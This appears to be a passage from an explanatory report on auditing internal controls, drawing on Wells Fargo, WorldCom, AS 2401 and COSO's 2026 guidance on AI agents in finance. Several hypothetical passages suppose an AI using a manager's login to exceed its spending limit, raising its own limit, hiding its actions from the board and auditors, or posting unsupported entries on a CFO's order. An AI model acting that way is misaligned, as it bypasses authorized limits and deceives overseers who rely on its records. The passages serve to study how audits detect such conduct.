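|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control doesn't let staff prevent or catch misstatements in time | Management; the audit committee learns that the auditor has sent the list |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the reporting | Management and the audit committee |
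| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through | Management, the audit committee and, through an adverse opinion, investors |

The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. A second control can make up for a broken one, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. Strong signs of a material weakness include a restatement, an ineffective audit committee, and fraud of any size by senior management. Fraud by senior management was the problem at WorldCom, and auditors have further procedures for it.

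The auditor doesn't have to search for anything below the top grade, and investors don't hear about the lower grades from it.

### What a signature on a review proves

In many important controls, a manager looks at some figures and decides whether they seem right. Auditors call these management review controls. Grant Thornton's *Snapshot 2025-11* (2025) notes that they often depend on the reviewer's judgment and tend to cover the complicated parts of the accounts, where errors are more likely. At the example company, a human approves the AI's accounting estimates through a management review control.

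For years, auditors often tested these controls badly. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reported on inspections of 309 audits that covered both accounts and controls. In 46 of them, or 15 percent, the audit firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. Inspectors found lesser faults in another 16 percent. In 39 of the 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, because auditors who trust the controls check fewer figures directly.

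Inspectors often cited auditors for insufficient testing of management reviews. Checking that each review form in a sample has a signature "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness", according to the alert. The alert is staff guidance and creates no new rules, but it explains in some detail what auditors should look at instead.

Auditors should find out what the reviewer compares the figures with, how large a difference has to be before she investigates it, what she does then, and whether she has the competence and authority to do it. They should also consider how detailed the review is, because a review of revenue by product line will catch errors that a review of total revenue would miss. For selected reviews, auditors need evidence of how the reviewer investigated the differences, what she concluded, and whether anyone corrected the figures.

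The alert gives an example of a company with four branches. Each month, the controller of each branch compares its expenses with last year's and with the forecast, investigates any difference above a threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test this, the auditor obtains the information a controller used and repeats the analysis to see whether it finds the same differences. It also sits in on some of the meetings or reads summaries of them. It considers whether the forecast is a reasonable basis for comparison and whether the threshold is low enough. It assesses the controllers' competence, partly from dealing with them in earlier years. It also needs evidence that the computer system produces complete and accurate figures, because even a careful review can miss problems if the figures are wrong.

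If auditors do all this, nominal approval of an accounting estimate should be fairly easy to spot. Suppose the example company's controller checks the AI's bad-debt estimate against a forecast that the AI also produced. The two figures will agree every quarter, so no difference will reach the threshold, and every signature will be in place. An auditor who asks where the forecast came from will see that the review can't catch anything.

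But a reviewer can pass this test without making the decision. If the controller works out the bad debts herself from payment records and her figure is always within $1 million of the AI's, the control is effective, even though the AI set the number and she has never changed it. The test also covers only risks to the accounts. When a purchasing manager approves 400 of the AI's proposals in a day, an auditor would want to know whether she could spot a fictitious supplier or a wrong amount, but the audit doesn't examine whether the company needed the goods.

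Inspectors continued to complain long after 2013. In February 2024, the SEC's *An Investor Protection Call for a Commitment to Professional Skepticism* listed the selection of controls to test as the second most frequent deficiency in one set of inspection findings. The third was the testing of controls over the information that reviewers rely on, which would include an AI's output.

### KPMG's answer and the senators' objection

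KPMG's chief executive, Lynne Doughtie, replied to the senators on November 28, 2016. She argued that not every illegal act affects a company's accounts or the controls over them, and that this misconduct had affected neither (Doughtie, 2016).

Her argument was mostly arithmetic. If an employee moves money from a customer's real account into several unauthorized ones, the bank's total deposits stay the same, and only the total appears in its financial statements. An outside consultant estimated that the unauthorized accounts generated less than $5 million in fees over five years, and the CFPB found less than $2.5 million in improper charges. Wells Fargo earned about $23 billion in 2015, so by the 5 percent rule of thumb, an error would have had to exceed $1 billion to be material.

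She also found that none of the employees involved worked in financial reporting or could influence it, so there was no reason to think that the people who cheated on sales had also influenced the accounts.

According to the letter, KPMG's auditors had interviewed the bank's investigators, lawyers and regulators, and had read reports to the board. They knew of an investigation that began in 2013 into "simulated funding" of accounts in Southern California, after which the bank dismissed a number of employees, including branch managers. In 2015 they followed a lawsuit by the Los Angeles City Attorney and read a report by a consultant the bank had hired to review its sales incentives. KPMG satisfied itself that the appropriate managers knew about the misconduct, and it had no information that top management lacked, but it didn't tell investors what it knew.

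So KPMG's procedures did uncover the misconduct. Auditors must report illegal acts they find, but they report them first to management and the audit committee. The published opinion covers the accounts and the controls over them, and KPMG had decided that the misconduct concerned neither.

Warren, Sanders and colleagues (2017) questioned that in an April 2017 letter to the PCAOB, writing that the scandal had plainly mattered to investors. Wells Fargo's shares fell 12 percent in the month after the news. In the last quarter of 2016, new credit card applications were 43 percent lower than a year earlier, and customers opened 40 percent fewer checking accounts. The senators also cited a review by the bank's independent directors, who blamed a decentralized structure that gave the heads of the retail bank too much autonomy. Those executives had resisted outside scrutiny and played down the problem,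 and the bank's central control staff had deferred to them. KPMG had approved the bank's controls five years in a row while that structure was in place.

The argument from harm is weak as a criticism of the audit. A company can lose much of its value through conduct that its accounts record correctly, and Wells Fargo's share price fell because investors learned something about its business that the accounts don't measure. The argument from structure is better. Auditors have to assess the integrity of top management and whether the control environment supports reliable reporting, and Doughtie wrote little about these in his letter, which dealt with sums of money and job descriptions. But to show that KPMG's opinions were wrong, the senators would have needed evidence that the same deference had weakened the checks on the accounts, and the directors' findings concerned sales. American Banker's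 *Lawmakers target Wells Fargo auditor over fake accounts* reports that a PCAOB spokesperson said the board would review the letter and respond.

Investors did receive a misleading figure, but it was outside the financial statements. Wells Fargo regularly reported how many of its products the average retail household used, and the unauthorized accounts inflated that number. The control audit didn't cover this figure because it applies to the financial statements and their notes, not to management's discussion of the results and similar material. The officers' certificate did, because it applies to the whole report. In 2020, four years after the scandal broke, the SEC took action against the bank for misleading investors about the figure, and John Stumpf, the bank's former chief executive, paid $2.5 million to settle SEC charges that he had certified reports he should have known were misleading.

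### A $400 million acquisition and a $12 million accrual

Suppose the example company's AI recommends buying a supplier for $400 million, equal to two years' profit. The directors read the AI's paper and vote for the deal. In the same year, the AI sets a $12 million accrual for warranty repairs. An accrual is an expense a company records before the bills arrive, here the expected cost of fixing products already sold.

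The auditor will spend far more time on the acquisition. A large one-off deal could easily produce a material misstatement, and Alert 11 mentions business combinations among the areas where auditors should test controls. The auditor will check that the board authorized the payment. It will examine how the accountants divided the $400 million among the supplier's factories, customer contracts and debts, and how they treated goodwill, the amount paid beyond the value of what the company can identify. It will also check who reviewed those valuations. If the reviewers were competent and the figures are sound, there is no deficiency.

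The auditor is supposed to understand how transactions start, so it may well find out that the AI chose the supplier. The head of strategy might explain that the AI proposed the deal and the board has accepted its last nine proposals. The auditor could record the remark in its files and mention it to the audit committee. But no control over financial reporting has failed, so the remark doesn't affect the opinion. Investors would learn nothing about the AI from this audit, just as Wells Fargo's investors learned nothing from KPMG about the unauthorized accounts.

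They would learn more if the AI had committed the money without authority, since a $400 million payment that no manager or director had authorized would be a very serious failure of ICFR. Under open delegation, though, the board has already given the AI that authority by resolution.

The audit may even leave out a supplier the AI recently bought. The SEC generally lets management exclude a newly acquired business from its first assessment of ICFR after the purchase, and the auditor may exclude it too if the reports disclose this. The company still has to account for the purchase properly, but the supplier's own controls may go untested for the first year.

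The warranty accrual is one thirty-third the size of the acquisition. An assistant controller nominally reviews it every quarter, but she recently moved from payroll, has never worked with repair data, and approves the figure within a minute of opening the file. An auditor who tests this review as Alert 11 describes will ask her how she would recognize a bad estimate, and she won't be able to answer.

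That is a deficiency even if $12 million turns out to be right. Under AS 2201, a control is deficient in operation when the person performing it lacks the necessary competence. The deficiency's severity depends on how likely an error is to get through and how large it could be. The estimate takes judgment and nobody else checks it, so an error could easily get through. The error could also be large. It can't exceed $12 million if the company has recorded too much, but it has no such limit if the company has recorded too little. If the repairs cost $30 million, the company will have overstated its profit by $18 million, well above materiality. An auditor could reasonably call this a material weakness and give an adverse opinion.

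It could also reasonably decide not to. Repairs may have cost between $11 million and $13 million every year for a decade, so that an error of $10 million isn't a realistic possibility. Or the chief financial officer may compare repair costs with the budget every month and investigate any gap of more than $3 million, which would probably catch a serious error in time. The comparison wouldn't do so if he investigated only gaps above $15 million.

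If the auditor finds a material weakness, investors will read that the company lacked an effective review of its warranty estimates. The company's and the auditor's descriptions of the problem may or may not mention that an AI produced the estimates. The company can then fix the weakness by hiring someone who understands warranties, and next year's opinion can be clean even though the AI still sets the accrual.

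### What the interviews might bring out

Walkthroughs make the audit more likely to find an AI in charge than the formal grades suggest, because the people who do the work have to explain it to an outsider in person. If the auditor walks through fifteen processes at the example company and talks to four different people in each, sixty employees will have answered questions about who does what. If an AI is in charge, some of them may be unhappy about it and glad that someone has asked.

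These conversations can produce evidence that no approval log contains. An assistant controller who is asked how she reviews the warranty figure might say she only checks that a figure is there. Two people at neighboring steps may each believe that the other checks the AI's work. The auditor also has to vary its tests from year to year, so staff can't be sure what they will be asked. At Wells Fargo, interviews were among the ways KPMG learned about the sales practices.

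How much a walkthrough reveals depends on how well the auditor conducts it. The PCAOB's inspectors found some in which auditors had merely confirmed that the process hadn't changed much since the previous year, and others in which they had read the notes of the company's internal auditor. Staff can also prepare. The night before, the assistant controller could ask the AI to explain the warranty estimate, then repeat the explanation well enough to sound competent. She would find it harder to get through a re-performance, in which the auditor gives her the repair records and watches her work out whether the estimate is plausible.

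The interviews help less if the AI has deceived the staff. They would honestly describe what they believe happens, and sixty consistent accounts would only make the deception more convincing. Automation also leaves fewer people to interview. A purchase that once passed through six employees may now pass through the AI and one technician who keeps it running. An attentive auditor would notice this and learn a good deal about who runs the process, but would have nothing to report to investors unless a control had failed.

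### How often the reports warned investors

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, measured how often control reports warn of trouble in practice. They studied companies that had to restate their accounts because of errors that traced back to weaknesses in their controls. They found that only 32.4 percent had disclosed those weaknesses before correcting the false figures, while the rest had reported effective controls. The proportion that disclosed weaknesses fell over time.

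Larger companies were less likely to disclose their weaknesses, as were companies that needed to raise money, clients of the biggest audit firms, and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Disclosure was more common when the auditor had put in more effort, or when the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. This pattern suggests that disclosure depended on incentives as well as on how hard the weaknesses were to find. For example, a company raising $400 million for an acquisition would have a strong reason not to disclose a weakness.

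The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports on a later study by these two researchers and Biyu Wu, which examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand, and 314 of the other 525 acknowledged control weaknesses once they restated. Of the 448 companies that admitted weaknesses, then, 30 percent had disclosed them before restating, close to the earlier result. The figures Cunningham cited for 2013 to 2022 are lower still.

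After a restatement, companies that had already disclosed a weakness in their controls were about 6 percent more likely to face SEC enforcement and 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class action than companies that hadn't. Their top managers were 15 to 26 percent more likely to leave. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim that they didn't know about it. Likewise, if a chief financial officer put in writing that nobody competent was reviewing the AI's estimates, and the estimates later proved wrong, her disclosure would be evidence against her.

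Both studies probably make the audits look worse than they are. Like Cunningham's figures, they leave out cases in which someone caught the problem in time. In addition, a restatement is itself a sign of a material weakness, so companies that restate will often conclude in hindsight that they had one, including some whose controls would have seemed adequate to a careful auditor at the time.

The most recent inspection results look much better. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, analyzes the reports that the PCAOB issued on August 13, 2026. It describes the improvement at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC as astonishing. These four firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. The article's question is whether the firms have really improved or whether an SEC bent on deregulation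 has made the inspectors more lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the PCAOB's internal process isn't public.

The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) points out that technology controls are already a common source of material weaknesses, and argues that AI strengthens the case for independent checks. The center was arguing on auditors' behalf against part of the SEC's plan to exempt more companies, but its point about technology is plausible.

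*Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, used confidential PCAOB inspection data and found that a significant and overlooked reason is auditors' failure to identify the relevant controls. An AI makes that mistake easier. At the example company, the obvious control over the warranty accrual is the assistant controller's review, because it was there before the AI arrived and produces a signature every quarter. But the figure now depends on the repair data the AI receives, the instructions it works under, and whoever can change them. An auditor who replaced the assistant controller with an expert and tested nothing else would still be testing the wrong control if the expert could see only the data the AI selected.

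## WorldCom: the audit rules on management override

Wells Fargo's auditor knew about the bank's misconduct but decided that it didn't affect the accounts. WorldCom's executives ordered their staff to make false entries in the accounts, and the outside auditor missed them for three years. Auditors call it management override when senior managers use their authority to get around controls that otherwise work. They now have to look for it in every audit, and this is the part of their work that comes closest to asking who gives the orders.

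### How WorldCom turned costs into assets

WorldCom, based in Clinton, Mississippi, carried phone calls and data, partly over other companies' networks. What it called line costs, the fees for those networks and its other costs of carrying traffic, made up about half of its expenses. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had built the company by buying others with WorldCom shares, so he needed the share price to keep rising. When the industry entered a downturn in 2000, he kept promising double-digit growth.

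The fullest account is *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three new directors whom the board had asked to find out what happened. They searched millions of pages of documents and files but couldn't interview Ebbers, the chief financial officer Scott Sullivan, the controller David Myers, or anyone from Arthur Andersen, the auditor. Their report is therefore stronger on what the staff did than on what the people at the top knew.

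WorldCom's books contained $9.25 billion of improper entries made between 1999 and early 2002. In 1999 and 2000, the company's finance staff cut reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, mostly by drawing down accruals for bills the company expected. They had nearly run out of accruals by the end of 2000, so in 2001 they began moving line costs into asset accounts under the label "prepaid capacity". They moved $3.5 billion this way in five quarters.

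The SEC alleged that executives chose the size of these transfers to keep earnings in line with analysts' forecasts. Beresford and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the ratio of line costs to revenue, which WorldCom reported as about 42 percent quarter after quarter, while the true figure typically exceeded 50 percent.

### One entry, worked through

On July 17, 2001, two and a half weeks after the second quarter ended, an accountant named Betty Vinson moved $560 million from line costs to Construction in Progress, an account companies use for networks and buildings they haven't finished. She credited the expense and debited the asset, and no cash moved.

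| Second quarter of 2001 | Without the entry | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Line costs | $4,290 million | $3,730 million |
| Pre-tax result | Loss of $401 million | Profit of $159 million |
| Construction in Progress | | $560 million higher |

An expense reduces profit at once, while the cost of an asset reduces it gradually over the asset's life. If WorldCom had spread the $560 million evenly over twenty years, it would have deducted $7 million from profit each quarter. That treatment is right for a cable that will carry calls for twenty years. But line costs paid for the quarter's own traffic, so WorldCom had used up what it bought by the end of June.

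The entry only postponed the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* explains that profits in later years would have been lower as the company wrote off the asset. Meanwhile, the company had the same gap to fill each quarter. WorldCom moved $743 million in the third quarter, $841 million in the fourth and $818 million in the first quarter of 2002. Myers later told the company's internal auditors that the entries were hard to stop once they had started.

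### How the internal auditors found the entries

Many employees already knew. Capital spending at WorldCom normally began with a form called an Authorization for Expenditure, and these entries had none. The staff who tracked the company's assets therefore had to alter their records by hand to match, and by the second quarter some were telling each other that something was wrong. By the fourth quarter, Brian Higgins, a manager who reported on capital spending, was refusing to work on the adjustment. In April 2002 nobody in the group that kept the asset records would post the latest entry, and Vinson posted it two weeks later. Buddy Yates, who ran General Accounting, emailed Myers "Where do I sign my confession?" after seeing a report that left the adjustment out.

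None of them took the matter to anyone who could stop it. They feared for their jobs and knew that the internal audit department reported mostly to Sullivan, according to Beresford and colleagues.

Cynthia Cooper ran that department. In May 2002 her team brought forward a review of capital spending, and on May 29 a finance director explained part of a discrepancy as "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors hadn't heard before. Gene Morse, one of her managers, got access to the journal-entry system and quickly found an entry because its amount was huge and round. Sullivan asked Cooper to put off the review until the third quarter, but she continued it.

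On June 17 she and a colleague, Glyn Smith, went from office to office asking the question. Vinson said she had made a prepaid-capacity entry but didn't know what it was for. Yates said he didn't know what prepaid capacity was. Myers said he had no support for the entries and wasn't going to create any. Eight days later WorldCom (2002) announced that it had wrongly moved $3.055 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002. The company filed for bankruptcy within a month of the announcement.

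A year earlier, in June 2001, Andersen's staff had met to consider how WorldCom's managers might falsify the accounts, and they listed the improper capitalization of costs. They thought it unlikely, but WorldCom had made the first such entry two months before. They tested capital spending by examining the authorization forms, which could lead them only to genuine projects. WorldCom refused their repeated requests for the computerized ledger, and they didn't complain to the audit committee. They also relied on software that flagged unexplained changes in the figures, but Sullivan's entries kept the figures from changing.

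### What AS 2401 requires

The PCAOB's *AS 2401* is based on a tougher fraud standard that the accounting profession adopted in October 2002. *AS 2401* defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement, so only intent distinguishes fraud from error. Auditors don't decide whether anyone broke the law.

Auditors must keep in mind that fraud is possible, regardless of their past experience with a company or their belief that its managers are honest. Managers can override controls in unpredictable ways, so good results from testing the controls don't rule out fraud. Auditors should therefore take three further steps in every audit: examine journal entries and other adjustments, compare past estimates with actual results, and find out the business purpose of significant unusual transactions.

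#### Journal entries and adjustments

The auditor first learns how the company prepares its accounts, including who can start a ledger entry and what approval each entry needs. The auditor then selects entries and examines the evidence for them. The auditor should concentrate on entries made at the end of the period, when false ones are most common, and ask the people involved whether they have noticed anything improper or unusual.

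The standard lists typical signs of a false entry: it is made to a rarely used account, comes from someone who doesn't normally make entries, arrives after the period has closed with little explanation, or contains round numbers. Vinson's entry of exactly $560,000,000 had at least two of these. The list isn't foolproof, since WorldCom's entry for the next quarter was $742,725,000, and HealthSouth's accountants used thousands of small entries. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that PCAOB inspectors commonly find auditors who never checked that they had the complete set of entries, or who tested none that met their own criteria for fraud. Andersen failed in a similar way when it relied on what WorldCom chose to show it.

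At the example company, the auditor would look at the fields that record who prepared and approved each entry. If it selected sixty entries and fifty-five named a software account as the preparer and the controller as the approver, it would know that the AI keeps most of the books. If the company had set up the AI to work under the controller's own login, all sixty would carry her name, and the auditor would have to ask how she had time to prepare them all. Either way, the approver field records only a click. If the entries have proper support, who prepared them doesn't affect the auditor's opinion.

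The AI also changes which entries look unusual. An entry is suspicious if it comes from someone who doesn't normally make them. When an AI posts nearly everything, its entries never look out of place, but one that a human posts by hand does. If the example company's chief financial officer entered $560 million herself on July 17, it might be the only manual entry that month. This procedure would probably catch someone like Scott Sullivan more easily at an automated company, unless he told the AI to post the entry for him.

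#### Past estimates

Managers who want to manipulate profit often do it through estimates, since nobody can prove an estimate wrong when it is made. So the auditor takes last year's estimates that carry a risk of fraud and compares them with what happened. Every forecaster makes errors, so the auditor checks whether the errors mostly fall in one direction.

If the AI's estimates of customers' unpaid bills at the example company were off by $1 million, $2 million, $1 million and $2 million over four years, twice too high and twice too low, that would look like honest forecasting. If all four estimates had been too low, profit would have been overstated every year, and the auditor would want to know why. But four years is a short record, and even a fair forecaster would miss in the same direction all four years about one time in eight.

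This procedure measures bias, so it doesn't show the auditor who made the estimate. The AI's estimates may well be less biased than those of a chief financial officer whose bonus depends on profit.

If the company keeps the AI's first drafts of its estimates, the auditor can also compare each draft with the recorded figure and the eventual outcome. If people's changes often brought the estimates closer to the outcome, that would suggest real review. If the changes often raised profit, the bias would be human. If nobody had changed a draft in four years, either the AI's estimates are excellent or nobody is reading them. The standard doesn't require this comparison, but an auditor already reviewing the estimates could make it with little extra work.

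An auditor who finds a bias must then judge whether its cause creates a risk of fraud, which is harder because fraud requires intent. The PCAOB's example is managers who order adjustments to hit an earnings target. An AI instructed to support profit growth of 8 percent a year could produce the same bias without such an order, by choosing the most favorable defensible figure each time. The person who wrote the instructions may never have thought about bad debts. The auditor should still read the instructions, because they are the closest thing to a record of what someone wanted.

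#### Unusual transactions

The auditor identifies deals that are outside the normal course of business or that are unusual in timing, size or nature. For each, it reads the documents and checks whether the terms match what people at the company have told it. It also checks that the right person approved the deal under the company's own policies and, if the other side will owe money, that it can pay. The auditor then looks for signs of trouble, such as a deal that is needlessly complicated, lets the company reach a financial target, or comes just before the year's end and is unwound just after it. Another sign is that managers seem more interested in the accounting treatment than in the business reason.

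The auditor would certainly examine the AI's proposal to buy a competitor for $300 million. It might find that the competitor has spare factory space, that the price is in line with similar deals, and that the board voted for the purchase. The purpose would be sound, and nothing in the procedure treats that as inconsistent with an AI having thought of the deal.

Suppose instead that the AI sells $15 million of goods to a distributor in the last week of December and agrees to buy them back in January, which lifts the year's profit above its target. The auditor should object to that deal. The procedure works well against transactions made only for their effect on the accounts, and equally well whether a person or a program arranged them.

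It may still reveal something about the author, because the auditor has to compare the documents with someone's explanation. If the head of strategy can only repeat the AI's own paper about the competitor, the explanation and the paper come from the same source and are poor evidence that the purpose is genuine. A careful auditor would look for evidence from outside the company, such as the seller's account of how the negotiations began.

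### Questions, and the fraud triangle

SEC staff pointed out in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that many PCAOB standards besides AS 2401 deal with fraud. *AS 2110*, which covers how auditors assess risk, requires them to ask the audit committee, management and others in the company where the accounts might be wrong.

WorldCom shows the value and limits of such questions. Andersen never spoke to the employees who were worried about the accruals for international line costs, and WorldCom's managers refused some of Andersen's requests to meet people. Cooper's team questioned the right people in May 2002, but two of them knew much more than they said. Still, one of them had already used the term "prepaid capacity", which gave the team a label to search for.

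At the example company, under either open delegation or nominal approval, the usual questions about fraud wouldn't bring up the AI. A director who thinks the AI is honest and useful has no reason to mention it when an auditor asks about dishonesty. The auditor would learn more from a more specific question, such as how often the controller approves an entry that she doesn't understand.

Auditors use a model called the fraud triangle to decide where to look for fraud. Its three sides are the conditions generally present when people commit fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a rationalization, meaning a way to justify the act to themselves. The Center for Audit Quality (2024) suggests keeping the model in mind throughout the audit.

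All of these conditions were present at WorldCom. Ebbers had borrowed heavily against his shares and couldn't afford a fall in the price, and the board had agreed to more than $400 million of company loans and guarantees so that he wouldn't have to sell. Sullivan had the opportunity because his staff would post entries of hundreds of millions of dollars on the basis of an email. His rationalization was that WorldCom should count the cost of unused capacity only when the capacity began to bring in revenue. Some of his staff told themselves that he must have found a loophole. Many of them didn't doubt his integrity, and *CFO Magazine* had given him an award in 1998.

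Some parts of the fraud triangle apply to an AI better than others. Opportunity applies easily, since an AI that can draft, post and reconcile entries has more of it than Sullivan did. Incentive applies in part. An AI has no mortgage or share options, but a goal such as 8 percent growth can influence its choices much as a bonus influences an executive's. Rationalization applies least well, because the PCAOB describes it in terms of attitude, character and ethical values, which auditors have no established way to assess in software.

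The triangle is more useful when applied to the people around the AI. An auditor can ask who sets its goals, who gains if it meets them, and who can change its instructions without anyone else noticing. With an AI, those people also have a new way to rationalize fraud. A chief financial officer who would hesitate to invent a figure may find it easier to accept a flattering one from the AI, especially if its figures have usually been right. WorldCom's staff trusted Sullivan for a similar reason.

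### Authority and override

Override means getting around a control, and an AI can make a public company's decisions without doing that. If the example company's AI spends $48 million on a warehouse under a board-approved limit of $50 million, the control has worked, and an auditor would be right to find no override.

If the chief financial officer tells the AI to post an unsupported entry and the AI obeys, that is management override. She is using her authority to get around the controls, and the AI is in Vinson's position. AS 2401 already covers this because it describes managers who direct employees to commit fraud or ask for their help, and the manager's conduct is the same when she directs software instead.

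The standard fits less well if nobody gives the order. Suppose an AI needs human approval to spend more than $50 million, and it uses a manager's login to approve a $120 million purchase itself. The AI has bypassed a control, but AS 2401 refers to override by management, which leaves out an AI just as section 302's duty to report fraud does. The auditor can still grade the failure of the spending control like any other, without deciding what to call the AI's action or whether the AI intended anything.

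The label "senior management" does make some difference. Fraud by senior management is a strong sign of a material weakness, and the auditor must report it directly to the audit committee. Neither rule would automatically apply to deception by an AI, even if the AI had more influence over the accounts than any executive, though a sensible auditor would still tell the audit committee.

Distinguishing an executive's use of authority from override requires someone to have set limits on that authority. WorldCom's limits were unclear. Its staff apparently considered it acceptable to post enormous entries on a senior person's spoken or emailed instruction, so Sullivan didn't have to break into any system. His entries counted as override because they broke other rules. Company policy and accounting principles both forbade treating line costs as assets, and capital spending was supposed to go through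 the authorization process.

If a company gave the AI authority over the controls as well as the decisions, nothing the AI did could count as overriding a control. An AI allowed to change its own spending limit could raise it from $50 million to $150 million on Tuesday and buy something for $120 million on Wednesday, and both acts would be authorized. An auditor should treat this arrangement as a serious flaw in the design of the controls, even if the AI has never changed the limit. The rules on override are therefore most useful at an AI-run company where humans still make some of the decisions and control the limits.

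### When the AI hides what it does

AS 2401 acknowledges that auditors can do little against good concealment, and that even a properly conducted audit may miss a material fraud. Audits rarely involve checking whether documents and electronic approvals are genuine, and auditors aren't trained to do it. Several people who agree on a false story can make it persuasive.

Separation of duties relies on the difficulty of conspiracy, which in most companies takes several people, any of whom may talk. If the example company's AI orders payments, records them and drafts the explanations that managers give the auditor, the evidence may be consistent without anyone having conspired. An auditor who is reassured by that consistency repeats Andersen's mistake of treating the absence of anything odd as a sign that nothing was wrong.

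The remedy is evidence that doesn't pass through the AI. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists third-party confirmations and documents from independent sources as ways to check what managers say. AS 2401 adds surprise visits to count inventory or cash. Records of what an AI agent did in the company's systems would also help, if the agent can't edit them, and COSO's 2026 guidance covers such records further. These checks could expose an AI that invented customers, but probably not one that misled the board while keeping accurate books.

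### Who commits fraud and who finds it

Evidence supports the emphasis on management. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study sponsored by COSO, examined every case of fraudulent financial reporting that the SEC alleged between 1998 and 2007, covering 347 companies. The SEC named the chief executive in 72 percent of the cases, the chief financial officer in 65 percent, and at least one of them in 89 percent. The usual motives were to meet earnings forecasts, hide a decline, lift the share price, raise money or increase the managers' pay. Most of the frauds inflated revenue. The next most common method, which WorldCom used, was to overstate assets or treat expenses as assets.

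These figures cover only the cases that the SEC found and chose to bring, and the SEC may prefer to pursue people at the top. Few of the frauds took place after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the study can't show whether the Act helped. Even so, 89 percent is high enough to justify a standard that treats senior managers as the main suspects. Auditors' experience of fraud therefore comes from human executives with human motives, and nobody has a comparable set of cases in which an AI made the accounts wrong.

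Auditors have exposed a relatively small share of corporate frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including WorldCom, HealthSouth and Enron. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, the media in 13 percent, regulators from outside the financial markets in 13 percent, auditors in 10 percent, and the SEC in 7 percent.

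After the scandals and the new fraud standard, the auditors' share rose from 6 percent to 24 percent, which is encouraging, though the later period was short. The employees' share may be understated, because a journalist who broke a story may have had a secret tip from an employee, and the researchers couldn't always tell.

Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' success to the fact that they come across fraud in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to go looking for it. A clerk who keeps the list of assets, for example, sees $560 million appear on it without having to investigate. But employees who speak up risk their careers. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where they can collect a share of what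 the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, against 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Act's protections for whistleblowers had made any difference.

If an AI does the clerk's work, nobody comes across a false entry by accident. Suppose sixty people at a company could notice the entry, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 70 percent. With twelve people, it falls to 22 percent. But employees don't decide independently. At WorldCom, dozens of people seem to have held back because they were all afraid of the same man, so the real drop might be smaller.

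When a company loses employees, it also loses resistance to fraud that a count of whistleblowers leaves out. Sullivan needed the cooperation of several departments. Every quarter more people objected, delayed or refused, and the last entry was hard to get posted. A chief financial officer with an AI agent that posts whatever it is told to wouldn't have to persuade anyone. A well-designed agent might refuse to post an unsupported entry, and the threat of being fired wouldn't change that. But a company can replace an agent that refuses too often more easily than it can replace a department.

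Some people who notice fraud work outside the company. Sales representatives from Nortel, which sold equipment to WorldCom, complained that they weren't getting their share of the capital spending in WorldCom's published figures, much of which didn't exist. A company with nobody left in its finance department would still have suppliers like these.

Software could replace part of what the employees did. Once Morse had access to the journal entries, he soon found a false one, and Robert Pierson, an operations manager who was looking for something else, found the false entries within minutes of getting into the system. A program that read every entry would presumably have flagged them in April 2001. But Sullivan's control over who could see the entries had protected him, and he could have controlled a program in the same way if its results went to him. Cooper's department also reported mostly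 to him, but she took her findings to Max Bobbitt, a director, and to a partner at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as auditor. Both told her to keep going.

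## The 2026 COSO guidance: AI agents in the finance department

Scott Sullivan needed people to post WorldCom's false entries, and by the end some of them were refusing. Companies have begun to use AI agents to post accounting entries. These agents have no jobs to lose, but they may post whatever they are told to. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) explains in detail how a company might control them. It applies COSO's 2013 framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or code, and it counts AI agents among them. It excludes older software that only follows fixed rules.

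### Advice without legal force

COSO commissioned the guidance from three accounting professors, a managing director at EY and a finance director at Meta. Companies don't have to follow it, because it isn't a law or an SEC rule, and it carries the usual warning that it isn't accounting or legal advice.

Auditors will probably use the 2026 guidance as a reference, though nothing obliges them to. Most US companies assess their ICFR against the 2013 framework, which is very general. One of its principles, for example, calls for general controls over technology. If an auditor asks what that means for an AI that drafts accounting estimates, the company needs an answer, and the 2026 guidance supplies one. COSO even describes parts of the guidance as "minimum control expectations", which sounds more like a standard than advice.

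COSO begins with the ways generative AI differs from ordinary accounting software. Unlike a payroll program that multiplies hours by wage rates, generative AI may give different answers from the same inputs and can state wrong answers confidently, so COSO advises companies to treat each output as a claim that needs evidence. The AI also changes often, sometimes because its supplier has updated it. An automated process can repeat a small mistake thousands of times before anyone checks its work.

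### Eight kinds of use

COSO sorts AI into eight types by what it does, because product names change too quickly to be useful. The examples below apply these types to the example company.

| What the AI does | At the example company |
|---|---|
| Extracts data from documents | Reads repair costs from dealers' invoices |
| Cleans and combines data | Puts different dealers' repairs into the same categories |
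| Processes transactions and reconciles accounts | Matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and posts the entries |
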